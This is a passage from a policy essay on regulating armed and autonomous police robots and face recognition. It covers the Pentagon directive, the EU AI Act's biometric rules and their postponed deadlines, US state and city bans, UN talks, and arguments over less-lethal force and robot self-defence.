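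Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the department for keeping the ambiguous phrase "appropriate levels". A commander who sets an area and a time limit for a weapon might satisfy it, and so might an operator who checks every target. The commander would not notice if the software mistook a phone for a pistol. Supporters of the phrase can answer that no single level suits both a missile interceptor with seconds to act and a slow ground robot, but that is a reason to set different levels for different weapons, which the phrase doesn't do.

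The directive applies to the Defense Department, not to police. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes that the United States has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in law enforcement or border control. A city could therefore buy and deploy a robot without the testing and review that the Pentagon would have to complete for the same robot, unless state or local rules required them.

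### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The 2023 text revised a 2012 directive. It expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version is publicly known, so the 2023 text is the latest available to the public.

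Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk, and asked how the department would respond if the new text shortened testing or reduced human judgement. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that merges sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Reviewers would then have to examine a target-selection program even if a person fired the weapon. This would suit misidentification cases better, since the mistake usually starts in the data or the software.

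Written rules also need people to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. These principles come from a separate 2021 memo and are not binding. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office responsible for teaching the principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

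### The European Union's limits on live face recognition

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers police but excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. National law still governs when police may shoot, and the Act would mainly affect the earlier step of identifying a person by face recognition.

The Act generally forbids police to use live remote biometric identification in public places. This means software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, while they are still there. It allows three exceptions, and only where the use is strictly necessary:

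- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in a listed serious crime, such as murder or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country must also pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. Even then, police need advance approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete the data. They may search only for specifically targeted people. Western Australia's watchlist of around 4,000 people would be hard to justify under these conditions because it included people whom officers merely wanted to check on.

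Even if police had permission to search a festival for only one armed robber, the software could still pick out a stranger. The Act therefore also forbids decisions that harm someone's legal position based solely on the system's output. That should rule out a robot that fires on a face match alone.

### Two people for every match

For high-risk systems that identify people at a distance, the Act also bars anyone from acting on an identification until at least two competent, trained people have separately verified it. In the Homeland Security experiment, single reviewers accepted 21% of the most convincing false matches. Two such reviewers would both accept only about 4% of them (0.21 × 0.21) if they made their mistakes independently, but close to 21% if the same look-alikes fooled both.

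The duty to make two checks doesn't apply to police, border or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A government could use this exception when a robot might fire, by arguing that two checks take too long during an attack. The duty also covers only biometric identification, so a false gun alert or a number plate matched to the wrong vehicle would not trigger it.

In 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's duties. The new dates below come from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

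| Rule | Original date | Date after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on live face recognition by police | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Two people to verify a match | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Approval for targeted face searches of recorded footage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

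The ban on live identification is already in force, but police using one of its exceptions won't have to follow the two-person rule until the end of 2027.

### State bills and the United Nations

American legislators have proposed bans that vary widely in scope. A 2026 Massachusetts bill would ban making, selling or using armed robots, and using robots to threaten or restrain people. Police could still use robots for bomb disposal and in emergencies involving an imminent threat, but they would need a warrant where the constitution requires one and would have to report on their use. The bill had to pass by 31 July 2026, when the formal session ended, according to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*. No report of its passage has come to light. Governing reports that an earlier version, supported by Boston Dynamics and the state's ACLU branch, failed in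 the previous session.

A New York state bill would ban civilians from arming robots, while one in Montana would apply to local police as well, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. In New York City, council member Jennifer Gutierrez has proposed barring the police from using armed robots or using any robot in a way likely to injure someone. Her proposal would go further than San Francisco's rule because it covers less-lethal force. But CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots* reports that it would not apply to drones, even though several companies have already designed drones that can use force.

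Autonomous weapons were a leading subject at a United Nations conference in November 2026 on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons in war. Experts there warned that few regulations existed, according to *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026). Dozens of countries had sought a ban by early 2023, but Russia, Israel and the United States opposed one. The conference works by consensus, so a few opponents can block an agreement. Even if one were reached, it would not affect most policing, because the convention covers armed conflict and not riots or isolated violence.

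### The case for banning every weapon

The digital-rights group EFF wants to keep all weapons off police robots and drones, whether a person or software controls them. Its central argument is that police tend to use emergency equipment in ordinary work, known as mission creep. It cites military Predator drones flying over protests.

EFF argues that restraint currently depends too much on manufacturers. Adam Bry, who runs the police drone supplier Skydio, said in 2026 that his company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones. EFF therefore considers San Francisco's rule too narrow. It wants cities to stop buying armed machines and to forbid robots and drones from causing any bodily harm, including with pepper spray, rubber bullets or Tasers.

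San Francisco's figures give some support for including less-lethal weapons. In 2025 its officers used foam baton rounds 38 times and flashbang grenades 31 times. Police use such weapons more readily because they expect them to do less damage. A robot carrying them would probably fire more often than one with a gun, so at the same error rate it would hit more innocent people.

A less-lethal weapon can replace a gun. The San Francisco Police Department reports one use of pepper balls in 2025, which it says prevented the use of something deadlier, though an investigation into a pepper-ball incident was still open. If the department is right, a complete ban on armed robots could sometimes leave officers with only a more dangerous option.

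Mission creep is not inevitable. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, told Har and Lauer that companies had offered police both face-recognition body cameras and special explosives for ending sieges, but departments did not want them. As of late 2022, San Francisco police had never used a robot to deliver an explosive, although they had owned some of their robots since 2010. However, New Orleans police have since published a policy that would permit armed drones.

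The Policing Project, which studies police regulation, argues that supporters of armed robots also need rules, because if a badly regulated robot hurts someone, the public may turn against all police robots, including those used for search and rescue. Human control is easiest to defend when an operator can see an attack happening and has no safer way to stop it. It is much weaker when the operator relies on a name or warning from a database, because the operator can't tell from the video that the record belongs to someone else.

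### A robot has no life to defend

Police may use deadly force to protect their own lives, and American courts judge it from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene. A robot facing a suspect alone has no life to protect, so this common justification for police shootings does not apply. An attack may damage expensive equipment, but police can repair or replace it. Governing applies the same reasoning to lesser force. Officers may frisk someone for weapons to protect themselves, but a robot does not need that protection.

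A rule that let robots fire only in defence of others would make many false alarms less dangerous. When police pointed guns at Taki Allen in Baltimore County, they thought he might shoot them. A robot could have approached and looked at the bag of crisps. Even if he had been holding a pistol at his side, the robot would have had no reason to shoot unless he threatened someone with it.

A police robot may need to use force to protect other people. If an attacker is shooting into a classroom or holding a knife to a hostage's throat, someone could die before officers arrive. This is a good reason to allow force in some cases, but only when a person is in danger, since protecting the robot doesn't justify force by itself.

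Police could also claim self-defence on behalf of officers near the robot. San Francisco's abandoned clause counted danger to officers as well as to the public, so police could have justified an explosion by saying that the suspect might shoot the team behind the robot. Sometimes that would be true, but if the team can move behind a wall, the robot gives them time to negotiate or check the report. Lawmakers could require officers to move back and use that time whenever doing so doesn't put anyone else at risk.
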